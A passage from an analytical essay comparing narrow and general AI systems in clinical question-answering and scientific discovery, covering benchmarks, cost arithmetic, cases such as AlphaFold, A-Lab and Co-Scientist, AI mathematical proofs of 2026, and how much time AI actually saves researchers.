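Feng and colleagues attribute OpenEvidence's lead to engineering for a particular group of users, and say it does not mean that general models can't do the same job. They gave the general models each question with little further instruction, so better prompts might have narrowed the gap. OpenEvidence's specialised layer also includes things that aren't AI, such as content licensed from JAMA's publisher. A general model with the same licence might cite better sources too.

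Specialised software can make a weak general-purpose model much more accurate. *EviDx* (2026) describes software that lets a model look up a patient's record and medical references, and discourages it from settling on a diagnosis too early. On multiple-choice questions about difficult cases from JAMA, it raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small general model, from 18% to 44%, and that of Llama 3.1 8B from 17% to 31%. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 66% with the same software, so the software did not make the smaller models as accurate as the stronger one. On open-ended diagnosis, the underlying model's medical reasoning still limited the results.

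### Whether medical training helps

Further medical training is the part of the layer closest to narrow training. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 general and medical models on 2,756 cases from online medical communities, with new cases added every week so that developers could not have trained on all of them. An AI model turned verified doctors' replies into criteria with positive or negative weights, and another checked which criteria each answer met. The score is the total weight of those criteria divided by the largest possible positive total, with a minimum of zero. If the positive criteria are worth 10, 5 and 5 points, an answer that meets the first two but makes an error worth −10 gets (10 + 5 − 10) / 20 = 25%.

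| Model | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | General | 39.2% |
| Baichuan M3 | Medical | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | General | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | General, small | 15.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | General | 6.4% |
| MedGemma 27B | Medical, small | 5.9% |

The very best general models beat the medical ones, but Baichuan M3, a medical model, comfortably beat Gemini 3 Pro, so Yan and colleagues go too far in concluding that general models consistently beat medical ones. They also see a case for small specialised models, because MedGemma, with 27 billion parameters, roughly matched Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is probably much larger. This is weak evidence of efficiency, because both scores are very low and Qwen3-14B, a general model with about half as many parameters as MedGemma, scored more than twice as high.

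For cases from January 2026, the team also gave some of the models access to medical references. Qwen3-14B's score rose from 8.7% to 15.5%, but GPT-5.2's only from 36.8% to 37.2%. As with EviDx, outside help improved the weaker model much more.

Comparing a medical model with the general model it came from is more informative, because it removes most other differences. *HIVMedQA* (Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on questions about HIV care and used GPT-4o to score the answers out of five. MedGemma 27B scored 3.87 for reasoning, compared with 3.51 for Gemma 3 27B, the general model of the same size and family. But two medical models built on earlier versions of Llama scored 3.40 and 3.45, below the general Llama 3.3 70B at 3.68. Medical training seems to help when developers do it well, but it does not guarantee better performance.

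The most relevant test for evidence synthesis is *MedMeta* (2026), in which models had to write the conclusion of a meta-analysis. The medically trained MedGemma did better than Gemma when both worked from memory. Once the researchers supplied the relevant studies, neither doctors nor AI judges found a significant difference between the two. So medical training seems mainly to have improved what the model remembered, and retrieval can provide much of that knowledge. The paper suggests that money may be better spent on retrieval than on further training.

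Specialisation can also make a model worse. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a medical version of Llama 3.1 8B understood medical jargon less well than the general version, and was more overconfident about it. *Fully Open Meditron* (2026) reports that medical training cut a 70-billion-parameter model's score for following instructions from 64.7 to 41.0. That would be a serious loss in a review tool, which has to apply written inclusion criteria exactly. Mixing in a small amount of general training data brought the score back to 61.9 while keeping most of the medical gains. A specialised medical tool may therefore need some general training to work well.

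### When a small specialised model is worth the money

A small model can be a good choice even if it is slightly worse than a large one. A standard language model needs computing power for each word roughly in proportion to its number of parameters, so a model with 7 billion parameters needs less than a third as much as one with 24 billion. It also needs about 14 gigabytes of memory instead of 48 at a common level of precision. A hospital can run it on a modest computer of its own, so patients' data never has to leave the building.

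*Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) tested specialised medical training in German, which has less medical training data than English. After further training on German medical text, a 7-billion-parameter model won about 3.5 times as often against a 24-billion-parameter general model as it had before. The paper calls the smaller model competitive, but it could still lose most comparisons if its original win rate was low. The trained models also sometimes mixed languages and wrote too much.

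Whether specialising a model pays depends mostly on how much it is used. If specialisation costs F, and each answer costs c₁ from a general model and c₂ from a small specialised one, the investment pays for itself after F / (c₁ − c₂) answers. At the February 2026 prices in Vishwanath and colleagues' peer-review file, GPT-5.2 would cost about 5 cents for a 1,000-token answer based on 20,000 tokens of retrieved text, excluding any charge for reasoning or search. If the small model cost $50,000 to specialise and 1 cent per answer, it would break even after 1.25 million answers. OpenEvidence receives more than a million questions a day, so it would recover the money in little more than a day. A hospital with 2,000 questions a day would need almost two years, by which time a cheaper or better general model would probably be available.

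### From specialised to general systems in mathematics

General models have quickly caught up with specialised ones in mathematics. In July 2024, Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved geometry problems. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into formal language before the systems could start, and the systems took up to three days on some of them.

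A year later, an advanced version of Gemini and an experimental OpenAI reasoning model each solved five of the six new problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limit of two 4.5-hour sessions. This fits the bitter lesson, since the systems that needed less specialised machinery did better.

This comparison does not cleanly separate specialised tools from general-purpose models. AlphaProof depended on a version of Gemini to translate practice problems into Lean. DeepMind slightly specialised the 2025 model by giving it extra training in mathematical reasoning, a collection of good solutions and some hints about Olympiad problems. The two contests also had different problems, and specialised systems had improved between them. Harmonic, a start-up, solved five of the 2025 problems with a system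 that wrote its proofs in Lean.

Formal systems kept one advantage because a computer can check their proofs, whereas people had to read and grade the general models' answers. When users can't easily check a tool's output themselves, automatic checking may matter more than a few extra points. Medicine has no equivalent of Lean, which is partly why the two clinical studies could disagree so completely about which answers were better.

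### An experiment that would settle the question

A better test would compare the same base model with and without the specialised layer, at the same cost per answer. Researchers could build four versions of one strong model. The first would have only ordinary web search. The second would add selected medical sources and instructions for clinical use, the third would instead add further medical training, and the fourth would have all of these. If the fourth did best, researchers could compare it with the others to see which part of the layer was responsible.

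Equal cost matters when comparing a specialised tool with the general-purpose model it is built on, because the tool may do better simply by doing more work, such as running several searches and checking its draft. Researchers could set a limit of 10 cents per answer and, if the model alone costs less, spend the difference on longer reasoning or more searches. They would also need to report the cost of building the specialised tool separately, since a company with millions of users can divide that cost among far more people than a hospital can.

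The questions should come from doctors before they choose a tool. Observers could write them down on hospital wards, for instance, and include difficult cases as well as quick lookups. Specialists would then grade the answers without knowing which version wrote them, with enough time to check the sources. They should score each answer and also pick the better answer from each pair, so that nobody could attribute the result to the choice of measure.

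The experiment would need more data than either study collected for any single pair of systems. If one version wins 40% of comparisons, loses 30% and ties the rest, the standard error of the difference between its win and loss rates after n independent comparisons is √(0.69/n). To measure that difference to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, researchers would need about 1,060 comparisons of that pair. Feng and colleagues collected 1,156 for the real queries, but divided them among six pairs.

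They should then repeat the test with weaker and stronger base models. Results from EviDx and LiveMedBench suggest that the layer would help weaker models more. If its benefit shrank towards zero as models improved, specialised tools would be a temporary fix for weak models, and their developers would have to compete on price, privacy or reliability. If the benefit stayed the same, narrow design would remain useful even when built on the best general models.

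## Can narrow systems find new results?

A clinical assistant mostly has to report existing medical knowledge. Narrow systems would also have to make new discoveries to give science most of what people expect from general AI. A few did so long before language models existed, though each worked in a small area that people had carefully prepared. In 2026, general-purpose models solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics, which is the best evidence so far that breadth helps with discovery.

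### DENDRAL and Swanson's missing links

A mass spectrometer breaks molecules up and measures the masses of the fragments, and a chemist then has to work out how the atoms were joined. Five carbon atoms, twelve hydrogens and one oxygen can form 14 molecules, and larger formulas allow thousands. DENDRAL, a Stanford program from the 1960s, listed the possible structures and used chemists' rules about how molecules break to eliminate most of them. It then predicted the fragments each remaining structure would produce and compared them with the measurements. King calls DENDRAL the world's first expert system, a type of program that applies specialists' knowledge.

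DENDRAL's successor, Meta-DENDRAL, learned such rules from examples. In the 1970s, its developers published previously unreported rules that it had found for three families of steroids. Chemists had chosen the families, supplied the spectra and defined what a rule could look like, and the program searched only within those limits.

Don Swanson, an information scientist, looked for new knowledge in existing papers. If some papers connect A with B and others connect B with C, but none connects A with C, then A and C may be linked in a way nobody has noticed. Researchers now call this method literature-based discovery.

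Swanson's 1986 example concerned Raynaud's syndrome, in which fingers and toes turn white and numb because cold or stress narrows their blood vessels. Papers on the syndrome reported that patients' blood was often unusually viscous, and papers on nutrition reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous. No publication had directly connected the two subjects, so Swanson proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. He searched the databases by computer but read the papers and made the connection himself.

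Three years later, DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah tested Swanson's idea in 32 patients, who took either fish oil or olive oil for 12 weeks. Among patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease, those who took fish oil went from standing the cold for about 31 minutes before an attack to about 47. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not clearly benefit. The trial was small, but it suggests that Swanson was at least partly right.

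The same method also produces many false links. Suppose a program finds 50 terms connected with Raynaud's, and each is connected with 200 foods and drugs. Even if half of the 10,000 results are duplicates, 5,000 candidates remain. If ten of them would help patients, only 1 in 500 is useful, and every candidate might need its own trial.

Two true links also don't guarantee a third. If the correlation between A and B is r and the correlation between B and C is s, the correlation between A and C can be anywhere in this range:

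rs ± √((1 − r²)(1 − s²))

If r and s are both 0.5, the range is 0.25 ± 0.75, or −0.5 to 1, so A and C could be positively or negatively correlated. Programs can rank candidates by how many B terms connect them (Swanson had more than one for fish oil), but this favours vague terms like "inflammation" that are connected with almost everything.

### A robot that tested its own hypotheses

The robot scientist Adam could test its ideas as well as generate them. Biochemists knew that certain reactions occur in yeast and that an enzyme must drive each one, but for some enzymes nobody knew which gene was responsible. Adam looked for these genes in four steps:

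1. It started from a logical model of yeast metabolism, which described the known reactions, enzymes and genes.
2. It found genes for the missing enzyme in other species and searched for similar ones in yeast. Each match became a hypothesis.
3. It deduced how yeast without that gene should grow when given particular nutrients.
4. Its robots grew the yeast and measured the growth, and Adam used the results to revise the probability of each hypothesis.

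Suppose Adam assigns a 60% probability to gene P being the right one. If it is, removing P slows growth 90% of the time, and if it isn't, 10% of the time. When the yeast grows slowly, the probability rises to 0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 93%. An experiment with the same expected result whether or not P is the right gene would leave the probability at 60%, which was a reason for Adam to choose experiments where the hypotheses predicted different results.

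*The Automation of Science*, the 2009 paper about Adam, reports that the robot tested 20 hypotheses about the genes for 13 enzymes and that its experiments supported 12 of the hypotheses. The team confirmed some of Adam's conclusions by hand. But when they searched the literature, they found that six of the 20 hypotheses were right but not new, because strong evidence for them already existed. That evidence was missing from the database Adam had used.

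The other discoveries were new, but people had supplied the model of yeast, the type of question and the type of experiment.

### AlphaFold

AlphaFold has had far more influence than Adam. It predicts how a protein's chain of amino acids will fold, partly by comparing the chain with related ones from other species. If two positions far apart on the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change at one has to fit the other. A neural network combines these clues with patterns learned from known structures.

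AlphaFold 2 established its accuracy in a blind test called CASP. The organisers collect proteins whose structures experimenters have worked out but not yet published, and entrants see only the sequences, so they can't look up the answers or train on them. *AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025) reports that AlphaFold 2's accuracy in the 2020 round was comparable to that of experimental methods.

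The system needed decades of other people's work. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) reports that biologists have published about 130,000 unique structures since the 1970s, and that a single one can take years and cost $100,000 or more. At $100,000 each, replacing the collection would cost about $13 billion.

Google DeepMind and a European research institute have released more than 200 million predicted protein structures. Manyika and Hassabis (2026) say in *AI is transforming science* that over 3 million researchers in more than 190 countries have used the database. Both authors work for Google, but independent evidence also suggests heavy use. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson estimate that 218,000 articles have used elements of AlphaFold 2 in their methods.

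The effect on science is less clear. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that researchers who build on AlphaFold 2 submit experimental structures at a 45–49% higher rate than others in structural biology, but publish only about 2.5% more papers. Google DeepMind supported the study, but the Innovation Growth Lab, which carried it out, says it kept full control of the methods and the report. Hill and Stein found that the total number of experimental structures had hardly changed.

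Both findings could be right. If a fifth of structural biologists used AlphaFold and it raised their output by 47%, total output would rise by only about 9%, which might be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. But the most productive laboratories may have adopted it first. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on their earlier records to reduce this problem, and they describe their results as associations.

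Hill and Stein use a better method to isolate AlphaFold's effect on later research. The predictions added little information about proteins that already had an experimental structure but a lot about the others, so the first group serves as a control. After the release, basic research on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16–25% relative to the control group, and by more towards the end of the period. Early-stage drug research on these proteins showed no similar increase, though the data were noisy.

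NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* also found that AlphaFold mostly helped experimenters rather than replacing them. Turning X-ray data into a structure is easier with a similar structure as a starting point. Among proteins with no solved relative, the paper reports that the probability that experimenters used one rose by 21 percentage points.

AlphaFold is the best example of narrow training producing new knowledge on a large scale. It also counts somewhat against Messeri and Crockett's prediction that AI will narrow what scientists study, because it drew attention to neglected proteins. But each AlphaFold prediction answers the same question, what structure a protein has, and people decide which answers matter and what to do with them.

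### How A-Lab's checking failed

A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, tries to make inorganic compounds that calculations predict will be stable. Software chooses the ingredients and the temperature, robots mix and heat the powders, and other software identifies the product from the way it scatters X-rays. If the product is wrong, the system tries another recipe. In November 2023, its builders reported that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

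Within months, the chemists Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and their colleagues concluded that none of the compounds was new. Chemistry World (2024) explains that the main problem was disorder. In an ordered crystal containing two metals, each metal has its own positions, like the black and white squares of a chessboard. In a disordered crystal, the metals are scattered across those positions at random. Calculations are much easier for ordered crystals, so A-Lab's targets were all ordered. About two-thirds of them were ordered versions of compounds that chemists already knew in disordered form.

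An ordered arrangement of atoms usually adds extra lines to a crystal's X-ray pattern, and a chemist can check for them. A-Lab's software didn't check for them reliably, and Palgrave compared its analysis to a complete novice's. Gerbrand Ceder, one of the laboratory's leaders, replied that a person could do a better analysis, but the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

In a later *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and reanalysed the other 40 by hand. They confirmed 36, and the other four were inconclusive. The success rate fell from 71% to 63% (36 of 57).

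Even the figure of 36 depends on what counts as success. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, point out that the correction counts partly disordered versions of a target as successes. A-Lab automated a lot of laboratory work, but nobody has shown that it discovered a new material. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends that studies state whether they report a design, a synthesized material, a measured property or a confirmed claim, which would have prevented much of the dispute.

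Better checking would not have made the predictions more accurate. Di Gianluca and colleagues tried to make 34 compounds that public databases listed as stable or nearly stable, and analysed the results much more carefully. Only three (9%) both formed a predicted ordered structure and were new to science. Ten formed disordered versions. The team used one fast method, arc melting, so some of the others might form under different conditions.

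They also discovered, only after a more thorough literature search, that other chemists had already reported three of the compounds they made. Adam's builders had the same problem with their database. A good literature tool could be very useful here, because checking whether a result is new is partly a retrieval task.

An earlier group did far better within a single chemical family. According to Di Gianluca and colleagues, Gautier and colleagues predicted and tried to make 16 unreported compounds and succeeded with 15. This may be because chemists already had good intuitions about that family. The comparison is consistent with the view that specialisation helps, but it doesn't prove that the narrower focus caused the success, because the two groups chose their targets differently.

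### Robin and Co-Scientist

Robin and Co-Scientist, both published in *Nature* in May 2026, use general-purpose language models. Their training is therefore broad, though their developers gave them a particular way of working. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Co-Scientist runs on Gemini 2.0, and Robin runs on OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7.

Robin combines three agents from FutureHouse, two for reading the literature and one for analysing data. Its developers applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, describe what happened next:

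- Robin proposed that patients might benefit if certain cells behind the retina became better at engulfing debris. It suggested drugs that could have this effect, and people tested ten of them on cells.
- It analysed the data and found that one, called Y-27632, worked. It then proposed an experiment to find out why, which showed that the drug increased the activity of a gene that helps the cells remove fats.
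- It used the results to suggest more drugs. The best was ripasudil, which doctors already use for glaucoma.

In the *Nature* version, the team also reported tests on cells derived from human donors. ITIF's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Could Strengthen Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2026) says that Robin analysed 551 papers in about 30 minutes, a job that would take people an estimated 540 hours. Robin was less impressive at analysing data, with its data agent scoring 47.9% on a set of biostatistics tasks and 15.3% on bioinformatics tasks.

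Robin's reasoning closely resembles Swanson's. Ripasudil is A, engulfing debris is B and the eye disease is C. The laboratory tests confirmed the link from A to B in cells. The link from B to C is still a hypothesis, because nobody has shown that patients keep their sight when these cells engulf more debris. Swanson's example was stronger in this respect, because a trial tested fish oil on patients.

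The developers know of no earlier proposal to use this class of drugs for the disease. But they told The Scientist (*An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*) that the finding was not yet a "move-37" moment, referring to a 2016 move by AlphaGo that surprised expert players and turned out to be excellent.

Co-Scientist's agents generate, criticise and rank hypotheses. In one test, the system suggested existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia. Experts chose five of its 30 highest-ranked proposals, and three of the five killed leukaemia cells in the laboratory. Some of the credit belongs to the experts because they made the final selection.

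A test on liver fibrosis, or scarring of the liver, compared Co-Scientist directly with a scientist. Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, asked Co-Scientist how changes in the control of genes might contribute to the disease. It suggested three types of protein that drugs could target. One of the researchers, Gary Peltz, chose two others after reviewing the literature. The team tested drugs against all five on tiny clusters of human liver cells. Drugs against two of Co-Scientist's three targets reduced scarring, but drugs against Peltz's two targets did not.

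This result is encouraging but could easily be luck. There are ten ways to pick two successful targets out of five, and in three of them both are Co-Scientist's, so this outcome would occur 30% of the time if all five targets were equally promising. The study's best-known figure, 91%, is how much the cancer drug vorinostat reduced a certain change in how the cells package their DNA, not how much it reduced scarring.

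Critics also doubt that the suggestions were new. Futurism quotes Steven O'Reilly of the biotech company Alcyomics as saying that the drugs are all "well established to be antifibrotic". Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026) says that only a handful of papers had linked one of them to liver fibrosis. Both statements can be true, and Co-Scientist probably found a promising idea that few people had noticed, which is useful but not the same as having a new idea.

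In another test, José Penadés of Imperial College London gave Co-Scientist a question about antibiotic resistance that his team had spent years answering. The university's article *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* quotes him as saying that it proposed "the very same hypothesis". But a forum post, *Sparks of Original Thought*, relays a *New Scientist* report that the system had been given a related earlier paper by the team, which may have contained much of the answer. The post also quotes Penadés as saying that Co-Scientist offered four other sensible hypotheses, including one his team had never considered and was now investigating. This last hypothesis is a better test of originality because nobody knew the answer in advance.

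### The proofs of 2026

The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are much more clearly new. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air flow, and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds. On September 8, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, which is equivalent to about 100 years of continuous work by a single agent.

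In October, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard some problems are for computers. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. Cleverer methods reduce the exponent, but under the hypothesis it could never fall below some fixed fraction of n. If that fraction were, say, a tenth, a problem with 900 variables would take at least 2⁹⁰ steps, whereas a method that needed 2 to the power √n would take 2³⁰, about a billion.

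The refutation shows that no such fixed fraction exists. OpenAI released it on October 26 with a computer-checked proof in Lean. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) separately refutes the hypothesis and reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. Many results about the difficulty of other problems relied on the hypothesis and have lost that support.

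No narrowly trained system has done anything comparable. AlphaProof, the specialised system that came within a point of Olympiad gold in 2024, worked on problems that human contestants could solve in an afternoon. A likely reason is that a famous open problem has no collection of solved examples to learn from. A model trained on many areas of mathematics can try methods developed for other purposes.

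Breadth may not be the only explanation. OpenAI used an enormous amount of computing power, and the developers may have given these models a lot of extra training in mathematics, as Google DeepMind did with the version of Gemini that won Olympiad gold. A comparison with an equally large model trained only on mathematics would help separate these explanations. The software that checked the proofs was also very narrow.

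The proofs are weaker evidence that systems need freedom to act. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up its method after hearing of unpublished work he was doing with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. On November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that infinite speeds can develop even without an outside force, and Terence Tao described heavy use of AI in his account of the proof that month. So people working with a general-purpose model can also reach such results. The strong form of the claim looks doubtful for narrowly trained systems, at least in mathematics, but the proofs don't rule out Aguirre's version, in which people direct capable general tools.

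### What the successes have in common

The narrow systems that clearly succeeded had three advantages. They had a fixed target, so everyone agreed what an answer would look like. They had plenty of data, or knowledge that specialists had already written down. They also had an easy and reliable way to check an answer.

| System | Fixed target | Data or written knowledge | Checking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
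| Meta-DENDRAL | Yes | Ample | Cheap | New rules for three families of steroids |
| Swanson's method | Partly | Ample | Needs a trial | One idea with partial support |
| Adam | Yes | Ample | Cheap | 12 of 20 hypotheses supported, some already known |
| AlphaFold | Yes | Ample | Reliable, using existing structures | Over 200 million predictions |
| A-Lab | Yes | Mostly about ordered crystals | Cheap but unreliable | Compounds made, but none shown to be new |
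| Robin and Co-Scientist | Partly | Scattered across papers | Cheap in cells, expensive in patients | Promising drug candidates |
| Proofs of 2026 | Yes | No solved examples | Cheap and reliable | Famous problems solved |

A-Lab shows why checks have to be reliable as well as easy to run. A system that runs hundreds of experiments with a faulty check will produce errors faster than people can find them. A-Lab also shows that the data have to be relevant to the prediction, since even a very large database of ordered crystals is little help in predicting whether a real crystal will be ordered.

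The proofs suggest that generality helps most when a problem has a fixed target and an excellent way to check answers, but no solved examples. Broad training seems to have made up for the lack of examples. Robin and Co-Scientist also used broad reading in place of a large dataset, but their ideas still need slow, expensive tests on patients. General intelligence may partly make up for missing data, but it can't easily replace a way to check results.

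These conditions come from the same cases they explain, so they need testing on others. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson similarly concluded, from AlphaFold alone, that AI can make progress possible on a bottleneck that is clearly defined and has existing data. A stronger test would be to pick several unsolved problems now, score each on the three conditions, and see in five years which ones narrow systems have solved. Predicting how a protein folds would have scored well in 2015, while explaining why regular walking improves sleep would score badly on all three conditions.

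### Choosing problems and inventing concepts

People chose the question that each system in the table worked on, although some systems chose smaller questions within it. Adam chose which gene to test next but could study only yeast. Robin proposed that the eye disease might respond to a change in how cells engulf debris, but people had chosen the disease. The Navier–Stokes problem had been on a public list of prize problems since 2000. King wrote in August 2026 that current systems rarely decide for themselves which scientific problems are important.

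Choosing research questions lacks the conditions that helped narrow systems with other tasks. Scientists disagree about what makes a problem important, and it can take decades to find out whether a question was worth asking. A system could learn to predict which questions will attract citations, but it would then learn to favor fashionable topics. More general models may choose better, but it would be hard to tell whether they did.

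Inventing concepts is also different from finding patterns. BACON, a program from the 1970s and 1980s, rediscovered scientific laws by looking for combinations of numbers that stay constant. For example, Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is and takes 11.86 years to orbit it. The square of 11.86 and the cube of 5.2 are both about 141, and the same relationship, known as Kepler's third law, holds for the other planets. But BACON's users gave it the distances and times, whereas Kepler had to work out that those were the quantities to compare.

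Another early program, AM, did generate concepts. It started from basic ideas about sets and arrived at prime numbers by looking at numbers with very few divisors. Its creator, Douglas Lenat, later concluded that it had worked largely because his programming language was already close to the structure of elementary mathematics, so small random changes to a program often produced a meaningful idea. King still calls it an unresolved challenge for programs to invent concepts that their designers did not specify.

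The strongest evidence against that judgement came shortly afterwards, on October 6, when OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many problems, improving even slightly on the approximate solutions that standard methods give is as hard as the hardest problems in a very large class. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof contains a completely new construction. AI can therefore invent at least some of the mathematical objects it needs to solve a problem that people have set. This construction will become a concept in the fuller sense only if mathematicians find it useful for other problems, and after two months it is too early to know whether they will.

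## Does faster research work lead to more useful results?

Most researchers use AI to speed up reading, coding and data analysis. The time they save leads to more results only if those tasks were limiting their output.

### The arithmetic of partial automation

Suppose a tool handles a share p of a project and makes that part s times as fast. The whole project speeds up by this factor:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

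This is the full version of Amdahl's law, the rule behind Gwern's argument that human overseers slow agents down. Here 1 − p is the share of the work the tool doesn't affect, and p/s is the time the rest now takes. If literature work is 20% of a project and becomes 20 times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.8 + 0.01), or about 1.23. A 100-day project would take 81 days. Making the literature work instant would save only one more day.

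| Share of the project affected | Twice as fast | 20 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.23 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 4.17 | 5.00 |

A tool that makes 80% of a project twice as fast saves more time than one that does 20% of it instantly. This favours general systems, because a narrow tool usually gives a large speed-up on a small share of the work. Making that tool even faster soon saves little additional time. Several narrow tools could together cover a large share of the work, but people would still have to do the work that connects them.

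The formula applies only if the tasks follow one another and their size stays the same. If a biologist reads papers while cells are growing, faster reading doesn't shorten the project, although it frees some hours for other work. Better reading can also reduce the amount of other work in a project. Di Gianluca and colleagues made three compounds before learning that other chemists had already reported them. If a thorough search let a team skip a quarter of its 80 days in the laboratory, the project would take 61 days instead of 81. A literature tool may therefore help more by preventing unnecessary experiments than by saving reading time, but this is hard to measure because researchers rarely report experiments they decided not to do.

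### The cost of checking

Someone also has to check what a tool produces. It saves time only if:

a + v + e × c < h

Here a is the time it takes to run the tool, v is the time it takes to verify the output, e is the expected number of errors that verification misses, and c is the time later lost to each of those errors. h is the time the work would take without the tool, including time lost to errors that people make.

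Suppose a review team has to extract data from 60 trials, which would take 60 hours by hand. A tool does it in one hour and shows the source sentence beside each number, so a person can check each trial in 15 minutes, or 15 hours in total. Three errors slip through and each add two hours of work. The total is 1 + 15 + 6 = 22 hours, so the team saves 38. Extraction becomes about 2.7 times as fast, compared with 60 times if only the tool's running time is counted. If extraction is 20% of the review, the whole review becomes only about 1.15 times as fast.

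Suppose an expert needs ten hours to appraise six trials and decide how certain the evidence is. An agent writes a conclusion in six minutes, but the expert has to read the same trials to check its certainty rating, which takes eight hours. There is still a 10% chance that a serious mistake slips through and wastes 40 hours, perhaps because a colleague plans a study around it. The expected total is 0.1 + 8 + 4 = 12.1 hours, which is longer than the expert would take without the agent. Skipping the check doesn't help if it raises the chance of a serious mistake to 35%, because mistakes alone would then waste an expected 14 hours.

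The agent in the second case is already extremely fast, and making it faster would change nothing. The tool in the first case is useful because checking a number is much quicker than finding it. Proofs in Lean are better still, since a computer does most of the checking. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, but this usually takes far less work than finding the proof.

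### Time saved in reviews

In *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Data Extraction With a Large Language Model* (2025), Gartlehner and colleagues compared two ways of extracting data in six ongoing systematic reviews. Either a version of Claude extracted the data and a person verified it, or people did everything. Across 63 studies, the AI-assisted method was about 91% accurate and the human-only method 89%, and major errors were about equally common. Using AI saved a median of 41 minutes per study.

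That is a modest saving, about 43 hours if every study saved the median. The estimate is more convincing than those that compare a machine's running time with the months a review usually takes, because a person checked the output and the reviewers needed the results. The models are now old, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes. Reviewers might still have to do as much checking, though, because they have to look at everything if they don't know where the mistakes are.

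### Time saved inside AI companies

The most detailed figures on agents come from the companies that build them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often its agents completed tasks without help after researchers handed them over. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

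To estimate roughly what such rates could mean, suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks that would each take them three hours, spend half an hour checking each result, and redo every failure from scratch.

| Success rate | Hours checking | Hours redoing failures | Total, instead of 300 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23% (March) | 50 | 231 | 281 | 1.07 |
| 46% (October) | 50 | 162 | 212 | 1.42 |
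| 25% (code for serving models) | 50 | 225 | 275 | 1.09 |
| 79% (monitoring) | 50 | 63 | 113 | 2.65 |

On these assumptions, delegation was barely worthwhile in March, but by October it saved almost a third of the time. The real saving may be larger, because a failed attempt often contains something useful and a short correction can fix it. In OpenAI's earlier report of the same name (September 2026), over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The time spent on those interventions reduces the saving from successful tasks.

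Better agents account for only part of the improvement. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks changed, so researchers may also have learned what to delegate. It adds that success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%, but that the researchers OpenAI interviewed still criticised the agents' research judgement. High-level planning made up a very small share of the agents' output in the September report.

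This speed is also expensive. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some used as much as $23,000 a day. An AI company pays less than list price for its own models, but few university laboratories could spend anything close to $600,000 a year per researcher.

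Researchers can misjudge how much time AI saves them. In early 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had 16 experienced programmers work on 246 tasks and allowed AI tools on a random half of the tasks. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. Coding tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026. But the programmers' misjudgment is still a reason to prefer timed comparisons to surveys.

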